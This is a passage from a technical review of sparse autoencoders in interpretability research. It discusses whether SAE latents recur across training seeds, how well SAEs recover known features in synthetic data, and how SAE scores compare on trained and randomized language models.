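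A low match between SAEs trained on different datasets is partly expected. An SAE trained on children's stories gets few examples of code or legal citations, so devoting latents to them would barely reduce its training loss, even if the network represents both. That explanation works less well for the Pile and RedPajama, which cover many of the same subjects. SAEs trained on these two datasets may divide similar material differently because some topics are more common in one than in the other.

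Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each used the same text in the same order for every run, so they did not test the effect of data order. Lim and colleagues warn that keeping the order fixed probably makes latents easier to match, and that stability might not hold if the order changed. Someone who retrains an SAE from scratch would normally change both the order and the starting weights, and might recover fewer of the original latents than these studies report.

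## What the latents that do not return represent

A latent that appears in one run but not in others could be one of three things:

- It could be noise, a direction that training happened to produce and that has no concept behind it.
- It could stand for a concept that the network represents but the other runs missed.
- It could be one of many ways to divide a region of activation space that every run covers.

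If a latent that does not return is noise, it should fire without a clear pattern. If it represents a concept the other runs missed, those runs should poorly reconstruct the activations on which it fires. If the other runs only divided the same region differently, they should reconstruct those activations about as well, using latents that point in other directions.

### Unmatched latents with good explanations

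Paulo and Belrose scored written explanations for the latents of two Pythia SAEs and found that some latents with no counterpart had high-scoring explanations. One latent in the first run fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. The best one-to-one matching paired it with a latent that fires on characters inside longer words. The similarity between the two was only 0.10, and the second latent's explanation scored 0.56, barely better than guessing. Another latent fires on articles and other common words in legal language, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its partner fires on punctuation and short connecting words, and had an explanation score of 0.46.

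These examples show that such latents exist, but not how common they are, because Paulo and Belrose chose pairs with a high score in one run and a low score in the other. Across nine runs, latents found in more runs had better explanations on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

A good score is evidence that a latent isn't noise, since it means the latent fires in a predictable pattern, but it doesn't show that the second SAE missed the concept. The second SAE might represent a country name in a court citation with two latents, one for legal citations and one for country names. Paulo and Belrose did not test whether the second SAE reconstructs these inputs badly.

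A latent that fails to match in one comparison may still recur in other runs. In the GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues, about a quarter of latents fail to match in any one comparison, but only 10% are unstable, meaning that they match in at most 5% of runs. More than half of the failures in a comparison therefore come from latents that return in some other runs. Latents would behave this way if they represented concepts that some runs find and others miss.

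### Removing stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable latents contribute by removing them from a trained SAE:

1. They picked N stable latents at random, set their activations to zero and measured the explained variance of what remained.
2. They did the same with 4N unstable latents.
3. They put each reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 in place of the original activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.
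4. They repeated this with ten random draws for each N.

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, but removing four unstable latents for each stable one more than compensates for this, since four unstable latents together account for about 1.6 times as many activations as one stable latent. Stable latents are also more likely to have very large activations.

Removing stable latents did far more damage than removing a much larger number of unstable ones. Explained variance fell substantially without the stable latents but changed only slightly without the unstable ones, and the same was true of the model's predictions. Removing latents also shortens the reconstructed vector, which could itself harm predictions, so the team ran a second version that restored the original length.

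The latents that do not return could be noise, but this result is equally consistent with their representing concepts that other runs missed. An SAE can leave out a concept that contributes little to reconstruction with almost no increase in loss, so some runs may not learn it. There is also some evidence that directions with low recurrence are useful. When Gerasimov and colleagues assembled a dictionary from latents that recur often and trained it further, some of those latents moved to directions that recur less. If those directions were pure noise, it would be hard to explain why training to reduce reconstruction error moved latents there.

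### What unstable latents fire on

Most explanations of unstable latents describe how words are spelled. Typical ones mention the substring "Tor" at the start of a word or words containing "cran", while stable latents fire on phrases such as "so as to" or on reflexive pronouns. Gerasimov and colleagues counted certain words in the explanations, using only latents with a detection score above 0.7:

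| Word in the explanation | Recurs in under 5% of runs | 5–10% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| Number of latents | 1,020 | 220 | 6,547 |

The difference is large enough that GPT-5, given 100 labelled explanations, classified another 100 as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy. Perfect detection scores were also 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. The word counts do not control for how often latents fire, so firing frequency may explain part of the contrast.

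Spelling patterns may be unstable because there are many reasonable ways to group them. An SAE could group words by "Tor", by "To" or by a mixture of several openings, whereas the phrase "so as to" has clearer boundaries. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain the unmatched legal latents that Paulo and Belrose found. Their SAEs were trained on MLP outputs in a different model, and those latents failed to match in one comparison, which is a much weaker condition than being unstable.

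### The region that unstable latents share

If unstable latents were random directions, those from different runs would have nothing in common as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with the decoder vectors. They first computed the effective rank of each group, using the same entropy formula that Wang and colleagues applied to attention outputs. A small set of vectors spans fewer dimensions than a large one, so they compared sets of equal size:

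| Share of other runs with a counterpart | Effective rank divided by 768 |
|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.59 |
| At most 5% | 0.65 |
| At least 95% | 0.81 |
| At least 99% | 0.80 |

Unstable latents thus occupy about 450 to 500 dimensions, and stable latents about 620.

The next test was whether different runs use the same dimensions. Let the columns of X_s be the unstable decoder vectors from run s, and let P_a(r) project onto the r strongest directions among the unstable vectors from run a. The share of run s that these directions capture is

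$$\frac{\lVert P_a(r)\, X_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F^2}$$

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all entries. A random r-dimensional subspace would capture r/768 on average. Directions from another run captured nearly as much as directions from the same run, even though the individual vectors rarely matched.

A simple classifier gave a similar result. It was trained on one run to recognize unstable latents from their decoder vectors, and it did almost as well on another run. Its F1 score was about 0.73 when "unstable" meant no match in any other run and 0.67 when it meant a match in at most 10% of other runs. Labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2.

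So unstable latents are not random directions. But a region of 450 dimensions is large, and two runs could agree on it because both fit activations with the same overall shape. A training failure could also send latents to the same region in every run, as Anthropic suspected for the encoder rows of very rare latents. The evidence for arbitrary division would be stronger if small groups of unstable latents spanned the same few dimensions in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results support one mechanism for seed dependence but don't prove that it produces every unstable latent. They also note that the size and membership of the two groups depend on the thresholds.

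### Twenty features in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether arbitrary division can make latents unstable. They used the synthetic data mentioned earlier, in which 20 of 100 true features lie in one plane and the rest point in unrelated directions. The space has 32 dimensions, and each input is the sum of eight features, all at strength 1. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 8 from several seeds.

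If the eight features are all different, about 34% of inputs contain exactly one feature from the plane and 50% contain two or more. When an input contains two or more, the SAE receives only their sum. Suppose two plane features have length 1 and point at 0° and 60°. Their sum has length 1.73 and points at 30°. Latents at 10° and 50° reconstruct it exactly, with activations of 0.92 each, so reconstruction error on this input does not favor the true directions.

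This ambiguity helps explain why the latents for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane cannot be the whole reason. If each run spread 20 latents around the plane, neighbours would be 18° apart on average, and nearly every latent would have a match, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of 46°. Most of these latents must therefore point partly out of the plane. This is probably because three latents are enough to rebuild any point in the plane, so the others can represent mixtures with other features. That would also explain why the runs agreed only partly on the space these latents span.

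The data still contain enough information to identify the features in the plane. For inputs on which exactly one unstable latent ĝ fires, the team computed

$$x - \hat{x} + \hat{g}$$

where ĝ stands for that latent's contribution to the reconstruction. If the SAE has reconstructed the other features correctly, this leaves the true plane feature. Grouping these vectors into 20 clusters and using the cluster centers as decoder vectors brought the dictionary substantially closer to the true one. The method is a diagnostic rather than a way to train SAEs, because it requires knowing how many features to look for. Explained variance also did not improve when the team fixed the new vectors and retrained the encoder.

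### Concepts that lie on curves

Real networks may contain similar ambiguity because some concepts vary along a curve or surface, called a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the days of the week formed a circle, years a helix and colours a curved surface. These shapes affect the model's output. Moving an activation gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers.

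Many dictionaries can fit a circle equally well. Suppose the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced around the origin, and an SAE has four latents in that plane, 90° apart. One latent points at Monday and the other three fall between days. Rotating the dictionary by one day (51°) moves the first latent to Tuesday and leaves the loss unchanged, as in the compass example. Repeating this rotation gives seven equally good dictionaries, each with a latent pointing at a different day.

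All seven would pass the usual matching test, since evenly spaced latents in a plane are never more than 45° from a latent in the rotated set. In three dimensions, latents can fail the test. For example, six latents pointing both ways along three perpendicular axes leave some directions 55° from the nearest latent, a cosine similarity of 0.58. A flat circle could therefore make a latent's meaning depend on the seed while the latent still counts as stable. A helix or a curved surface could also make the latent count as unstable.

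Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space around the manifold, and the whole group fires at every point.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, such as one day, and few fire together.
- In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges fire at each point.

On synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, four of them present in each input, capture was best when k was near 4. Higher values of k led to dilution, which could help explain why agreement between seeds falls as k rises.

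Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and mostly found dilution. When they rebuilt each manifold from a growing number of latents, the reconstruction kept improving long after there were enough latents to span the manifold's dimensions. In the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that tracked the decade.

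When Bhalla and colleagues compared the five types of SAE, the decoder vectors agreed only weakly. But activations agreed strongly on inputs from a single manifold, so the SAEs represented the same shape with different latents. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds should have the same effect, but they varied the type of SAE, not the seed. It is unclear whether manifolds like these explain the unstable latents in GPT-2, which mostly respond to spelling. Neither study tested whether groups of unstable latents cover a particular manifold.

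Decoder similarity is a poor way to find such groups, because latents that cover different parts of a manifold need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with statistics on which latents tend to fire together and which tend not to. They recovered known manifolds, such as temperature and colour, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific writing. They still consider the method unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

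### Attribution graphs from different seeds

Researchers use SAEs to trace how a network computes something, often with an attribution graph, whose edges estimate how much each latent in one layer affects each latent in a later layer. If the latents are partly arbitrary, the graph might be too. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on Pythia-70M with TopK SAEs for two neighbouring layers. The graph is the matrix

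$$W = E\,J\,D$$

where D holds the earlier SAE's decoder vectors, J is the derivative of the later layer's activations with respect to the earlier layer's, and E holds the later SAE's encoder rows. Each entry is the rate at which one later pre-activation changes with one earlier activation.

Li trained SAEs from six seeds and tried to rebuild each run's graph from another's. One method paired latents one-to-one. The other wrote each decoder vector and encoder row as a weighted sum of up to 32 from the other run. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than an empty graph. Li also compared two runs that started from the same weights but used the training data in a different order:

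| Part of the graph and method | Different seeds | Different data order only |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, one-to-one pairs | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph, weighted sums | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| One run's active latents, rebuilt from all latents in the other | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One run's active latents, rebuilt from active latents in the other | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The gain from weighted sums supports the idea that runs divide the same space differently. Only 20% of decoder vectors had a single counterpart close enough to replace them (a cosine similarity of about 0.9), but combinations recovered much more of the graph and did better than random combinations with the same number of latents. The low scores in the last column show that data order matters even when the starting weights are identical. The six seeds also differed in data order, so the first column measures the combined effect of starting weights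 and data order.

Much of the agreement disappears because attribution graphs include only the latents that are active on the input. A latent in one run might correspond to a sum of five in another, of which only three are among the k largest on a given token. The other two would be left out of the graph even if they narrowly missed the cutoff. Li confirmed that such near misses cause most of the loss. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference between 0.85 and 0.47, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%.

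A circuit read off one SAE, as a list of active latents and the edges between them, may therefore look different after retraining, even if the underlying computation is the same. Comparing circuits across seeds requires matching groups of latents and keeping those just below the cutoff. The cutoff also causes problems within a single run. In a public pair of SAEs for the same two layers, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer 84% of the time.

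These results come from one small model and SAEs trained on only 200 million activation vectors. Agreement between seeds on Pythia-70M rises considerably with longer training, so graphs from longer runs might transfer better. Li's scores also compare graphs with each other, not with what the network does. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, more accurate predictions of the SAE's activations led to worse predictions of the model's output.

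A more direct test would compare how edits change the output, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* does for pairs of matched latents. Its score divides the squared difference between the two output changes by the squared size of the first. Replacing the single match with one of Li's weighted sums would show whether another run can reproduce an unstable latent's effect without containing that latent.

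## Testing recovery on synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so a latent that returns in every run could still be wrong every time. Researchers can test for this on synthetic data, where they choose the features themselves. They draw a dictionary of random directions d₁ to d_m, switch on a few of them for each input, and add them up:

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

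Researchers train the SAE only on the sums, then match its decoder vectors to the true directions. They report either the average cosine similarity of the pairs or the share of true features that have a close match.

### When the data determine one dictionary

The compass data from the first section fit two dictionaries equally well. The spark condition rules out one source of such ties. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, meaning the fewest vectors that can cancel to zero when each has a nonzero weight. If at most k latents are active at once, the condition is

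$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k$$

Equivalently, no two different combinations of k or fewer latents produce the same vector. If two did, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k dictionary vectors that equals zero.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the condition can hold only if k is at most d/2. The compass dictionaries use two latents per input in two dimensions, so they don't satisfy it. Random directions almost always have the largest possible spark, d + 1.

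The spark condition gives each vector a unique code in a given dictionary, but a different dictionary might still fit the same data. The theorem of Song and colleagues mentioned earlier, which they adapt from a 2015 result by Hillar and Sommer, rules this out. If dictionaries D and D′ both satisfy the condition and exactly reconstruct the theorem's special set of examples, then

$$D' = D P \Lambda$$

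where P reorders the vectors and Λ rescales them, possibly flipping their signs.

A TopK SAE satisfies the spark condition if encoding a decoded vector always returns the original activations. The encoder gives only one output per vector, so it couldn't recover two different sets of activations that decoded to the same vector. Researchers can estimate this round-trip error and the reconstruction error on real data. They can't check whether the data contain the set of examples the theorem needs, because that depends on the unknown true features.

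To derive the spark condition from perfect reconstruction, Song and colleagues assume that every possible combination of k latents occurs in the training data. Language data probably don't contain every combination. For example, "lion" never occurs without "starts with L", which makes absorption possible.

### Four sets of test data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that earlier synthetic tests typically had about two features per dimension, while SAEs in practice often have 32 to 256 latents per dimension. Their own test has 32 features per dimension. The main experiments differ widely in scale:

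| | Dimensions | True features | Active per input | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 8 | 16 | 3 | 16 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 on average | 3,200 |
| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 3,072 to 12,288 | About 60 | Same as true features |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 34 on average | 4,096 |

At these sparsity levels, all four true dictionaries should satisfy the spark condition. For the third row, Choi and colleagues also provide direct evidence that the data contain enough information to recover the true directions. They tested ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for each input, and it matched the true directions with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92 in all 16 settings. When an ordinary SAE fails on these data, the cause must therefore be its encoder or its training.

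One other experiment violates the condition. To study the effect of a wrong k, Song and colleagues used 40 features in 8 dimensions, with 8 active at a time. Recovery was best at k = 8 and fell faster below that value than above it, so they recommend setting k at 1.2 to 1.5 times the best guess of the true value. However, any 8 linearly independent vectors can reconstruct every point in 8 dimensions exactly if weights can be negative. The asymmetry agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*, but the recommended range needs to be tested in a larger space.

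### Why the ranking of ReLU and TopK reverses

In the 8-dimensional test, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features, and ReLU SAEs reached 0.63. The ReLU score peaked at 0.72 during training and then declined. Its final value is close to chance, since 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6 under the same matching.

The test may also have favoured TopK. Song and colleagues drew feature strengths from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. A ReLU SAE needs two latents for a feature that can take either sign, so it needed 32 for the 16 features in this test, but it had only 16. The TopK encoder in the paper's proof selects latents by absolute size and keeps their signs, so 16 latents were enough if the experiment used the same encoder.

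TopK also did best in Korznikov and colleagues' test, where feature strengths were always positive. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

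Choi and colleagues found a different pattern. They varied the number of features and how unequal their frequencies were, making the feature ranked r appear with a probability proportional to 1/r^β. An exponent β of 0 makes all features equally common. Each cell gives the average similarity to the true features for ReLU, then for TopK:

| True features | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
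| 3,072 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.70, 0.89 | 0.33, 0.75 |
| 6,144 | 0.97, 0.81 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.37, 0.70 | 0.16, 0.55 |
| 9,216 | 0.78, 0.23 | 0.51, 0.46 | 0.36, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.45 |
| 12,288 | 0.37, 0.18 | 0.44, 0.30 | 0.27, 0.35 | 0.17, 0.36 |

ReLU matches or beats TopK when feature frequencies are equal or moderately unequal, and TopK does better when they are very unequal. Chance is about 0.14, so TopK learned very little from 9,216 equally common features. Choi and colleagues tried three values of k and reported the best, so a poor choice of k does not explain ReLU's lead there.

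Interference may explain why ReLU has trouble with rare features. Suppose an encoder reads each feature by taking the dot product of the input with that feature's direction. If k other features are on at strength 1, the reading for an absent feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

This is 0.28 for 60 active features in 768 dimensions. As in the pentagon example, a ReLU latent needs a negative bias to keep this interference from activating it, and rarer features need a more negative bias. With 9,216 equally common features, each is on in about 1 of 154 inputs, and a bias of −0.69 makes false firings about as common as true ones. At β = 1.0, the rarest feature is on in about 1 of 1,500 inputs, and equalizing false and true firings takes a bias of −0.90. That leaves only 0.10 of a feature's strength of 1, unless the encoder amplifies its input,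 which also amplifies the interference. TopK selects latents by comparing them with each other, so it subtracts nothing from the activations it keeps.

ReLU's lowest scores may also reflect poor training. At β = 1.0, its explained variance was negative in all four settings, so its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average vector. But TopK was already ahead at β = 0.7, where ReLU's explained variance was positive.

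TopK's failure on many equally common features is harder to explain. Its score on 9,216 features rises from 0.23 to 0.51 as β goes from 0 to 0.7. Perhaps it learns the common features first, which makes the others easier to separate, and it can't do this when all features are equally common. Crowding alone can't explain the failure, because TopK succeeded with 32 features per dimension in the test by Korznikov and colleagues but failed with 12 here.

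The hard limit on each input doesn't fully explain TopK's success in that test either. BatchTopK lacks this limit, yet Choi and colleagues found that it scored about the same as TopK on equally common features (for example, 0.22 against 0.23 with 9,216 features). Training length is one possible cause of the conflict. Choi and colleagues made five passes over a million inputs, and learning directions with 768 entries may take more data than learning directions with 100. Training on both datasets with the same code would help settle this.

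### Correct directions with wrong activations

An SAE can recover a feature's direction and still be wrong about which inputs contain the feature. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference has a standard deviation of 0.45. Even an encoder that used the true directions would give about 40 of the 3,180 absent features a reading above 1, the strength of a present feature. TopK probably learned the right dictionary anyway because these errors change from input to input and largely average out.

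To measure how much accuracy the encoder loses, Choi and colleagues froze each trained decoder and used an iterative algorithm to find better activations for every input. For ReLU SAEs on 3,072 equally common features, this raised the average correlation between the latents' activations and the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98, and explained variance from 0.66 to 0.89. For the TopK SAE that failed on 9,216 features, the correlation stayed at 0.05 because the dictionary had the wrong directions.

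### Why frequent features win

Leaving out a feature that appears with probability p at strength a adds roughly p·a² to the average squared error. In the second version of Korznikov and colleagues' test, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000. Learning the most common feature therefore reduces the error about 20,000 times as much as learning the rarest. Latents for common features also get more updates.

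On these data, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance and found almost only the most common features. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

An SAE can explain much of the variance while recovering few features because some features activate far more often than others. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The rest of the explained variance must come from latents that don't match any single feature. These SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature, so a shortage of latents doesn't explain why they missed the rare ones.

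A narrow dictionary makes the bias stronger. Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten groups of 80, drew each input from a single group, and trained SAEs with 80 latents. When a group's frequency was proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the number of latents it received was proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.34. This formula gives the most common group about 36 latents and the rarest fewer than 2, although both contain 80 features and the most common group appears only ten times as often.

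The same pattern appeared between seeds. In a larger test with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, frequently active latents had closer matches in other runs than rarely active ones did, as in language models.

### Correlated and hierarchical features

Most of these tests switch features on independently, which concepts in text don't do. The SynthSAEBench data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are more realistic in several ways:

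- Frequencies are unequal, ranging from 1 in 2,000 inputs to 2 in 5 before the other rules apply.
- Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".
- Features with the same parent never appear together, and a feature is stronger when its parent is stronger.
- Additional correlations make some unrelated features more or less likely to appear together.

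On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

Each latent was treated as a detector for the true feature closest to its decoder vector. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers, trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.97. The activations therefore contain nearly all the information needed to detect these features, and the SAEs lose part of it. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when those features were absent.

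Here too, better reconstruction did not reliably mean better recovery. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly, while MP-SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed it best but recovered features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, the MP-SAEs explained more variance but matched the true features less well. A more flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps between features to lower reconstruction error without learning the features. Stronger correlations between features also raised explained variance while slightly lowering F1.

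The ranking of designs again depended on the data. When feature strengths varied more from input to input, the decoders of ReLU SAEs matched the known features most closely, although every design became worse at detecting features.

The true features in these data are directions by construction, so failures to recover them can't be blamed on nonlinear concepts. But a method that succeeds here may still fail on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, and that real activations may have properties no one has thought to simulate.

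### Whether agreement between seeds predicts recovery

On real activations, researchers can measure agreement between runs but not recovery, so it would help if one predicted the other. Across their synthetic settings, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the two for decoder vectors and 0.99 for activations. Much of this may reflect how hard each dataset is, since easy data raise both scores for every method. Someone choosing between methods for one network needs agreement to predict recovery within a single setting, and there it can fail badly. These are the results for 9,216 features at β = 1.0:

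| | Decoder match to true features | Decoder agreement between seeds | Activation agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| BatchTopK | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| MP-SAE | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| ReLU | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

MP-SAE has the highest decoder agreement, but its dictionary is nearly the worst. Its low activation agreement is a sign of this problem.

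If two latents each have a cosine similarity of c with the same true feature and their errors are independent, their similarity to each other is about c². For TopK on 6,144 equally common features, recovery was 0.81, which gives a c² of 0.66, close to the measured agreement of 0.67 between runs. For MP-SAE in the table, c² is 0.04, but its runs agree far more than that, so their errors must be shared.

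Agreement between runs can also change without any change in recovery. Song and colleagues used 80 latents and synthetic data with 800 equally common features in 20 dimensions. When they divided the features into 100 groups and drew each input from one group, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but the match to the true features stayed at about 0.74. Random directions would score about 0.67 on that match, so recovery was modest in both cases.

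The opposite failure occurs when an SAE has more latents than there are features. In the earlier test with 160 latents for 80 true features, the latents in each run matched the true features much better than they matched the latents in the other run. Many latents were near-duplicates of the same true feature, and similarity to the true features stayed high well beyond the 80th-best latent. Each run had several good candidates for every feature, so the latents that best matched the true features were not always the ones that best matched the other run.

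Recovery and agreement were both low when there were too few latents. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. Having fewer latents than features could in principle lower agreement even if every latent were correct, because two runs could learn different subsets of the features.

Song and colleagues point out that a dictionary can be too narrow overall and still have more latents than it needs for a common subject. Surplus latents can therefore matter even if, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume, SAEs for language models are always narrower than the number of true features. A latent that doesn't reappear in another training run could be one of several good versions of a common feature or a poor approximation of a rare one. A narrower dictionary might fix the first problem, but it would make the second worse.

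## Comparing against random networks and random dictionaries

Results on synthetic data may not carry over to a language model. With a real model, researchers can instead randomize the network and train an ordinary SAE on it, or keep the trained network and hold part of the SAE at random values. They then measure the SAE's scores again. If a score barely changes, it is poor evidence about whatever the randomization removed.

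### Explanation scores on random networks

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had k = 32 and 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- The step-0 version has the weights that the model had before any training.
- A re-randomized version replaces every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. This includes the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.
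- Another re-randomized version does the same but keeps the trained embeddings.
- The control keeps the trained weights but feeds in fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word never enters the network as the same vector twice.

For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations for 100 random latents, and the team scored them by fuzzing. The score is the chance that a correctly highlighted example ranks above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained model and the three random networks overlapped, while the control scored near 0.5. Explained variance was broadly similar for the trained and random networks and often far lower for the control.

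The random networks did worse relative to the trained one when the models were small. One possible reason is the width of the SAEs. Those for Pythia-6.9B have 262,144 latents, about five for every token in the vocabulary, while those for Pythia-70M have 32,768, fewer than one per token. But width can't be the whole explanation, because on Pythia-160M the versions kept their relative order when Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents from about 12,000 to 98,000.

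The explanation score also did not reflect large differences between SAEs. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and k = 4 reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its explanations scored about the same.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the random networks' latents to be simpler, so they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. For one latent, let p_v be the share of its total activation that falls on token v, across the examples on which it fires most strongly. The token entropy is

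$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1.

In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The examples from Pythia-6.9B fit this pattern. Latents from the random versions fire on "trainers", "papers", "small" or "tasks", while a latent from layer 8 of the trained model fires on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic agencies.

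Entropy alone does not measure abstractness, because the control's latents had consistently high entropy but made no sense. Entropy and explanation score together are more informative. In the random networks, latents that fired on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained network had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

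The written explanations can hide this difference. One latent from a re-randomized network fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the explanation would think a network with random weights had learned this concept.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a similar entropy to compare latents within one trained GPT-2, counting every position where a latent fires. Here too, latents that rarely recur across seeds tended to have lower entropy and to fire on punctuation and fragments of words. Latents that almost always recur ranged from those for single words to those for concepts that can be worded in many ways.

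### How structure in text passes through random weights

A random network is still a fixed function. If "papers" always enters a random layer as the same vector, the layer's output for it is also roughly the same each time, apart from what attention mixes in from earlier tokens. The residual stream helps preserve this consistency, since each layer adds to the token's vector without replacing it. An SAE can then find a direction for "papers" at any depth.

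The same argument applies to any sparse structure in the input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz + noise, where D holds the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W \cdot \text{noise}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. An SAE that could find the columns of D in the input may also find the columns of WD in the output.

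This equation leaves out the nonlinear functions in random layers, so Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a small random network with a ReLU. The input points lay along separate arms, one for each feature. The output points did too, with fewer of them between the arms, so the random network may even have made the data look sparser.

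A larger experiment compared data made from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs reconstructed the sparse data with much sparser activations than they needed for the noise, but the difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random network. This suggests that random networks produce fairly sparse outputs whatever their input. The team found signs of the same effect in word vectors and in Pythia's embeddings, but left open whether sparsity preserved from the input or sparsity added by the network matters more in a full transformer.

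Added sparsity alone cannot produce good explanations. An explanation has to predict which text makes a latent fire, which is possible only if the text and the activations are consistently related. The control removes this relation by giving a token a different vector each time it appears, which explains why its scores fell to chance even though its weights were trained.

### Where random networks do worse

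In the shuffled-weight test of Bricken and colleagues, described in the first section, the shuffled network had a higher median simulation score than the trained one, although Heap and colleagues cite the test as a case in which explanation scores separated trained and random networks well. The difference was clearer when people read the latents. The shuffled network's latents, apart from the single-token ones, fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations of them that made much sense.

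Board games let researchers test dictionaries against known labels. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small transformers, one that had learned to predict moves in chess and one in Othello. The networks' input is only a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", but the position follows from the moves, so the researchers could label every input with facts such as "there is a knight on f3". In chess, 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 such facts.

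Their coverage score measures whether single latents detect them:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{\lvert G \rvert} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g)$$

For each fact g in the set G, F₁(i, t; g) is the F1 score for detecting g by checking whether latent i exceeds a fraction t of its maximum activation. A second score measures whether latents can reconstruct the whole board. To compute it, the team finds latents that detect some fact with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, then uses them to predict the positions in another 1,000.

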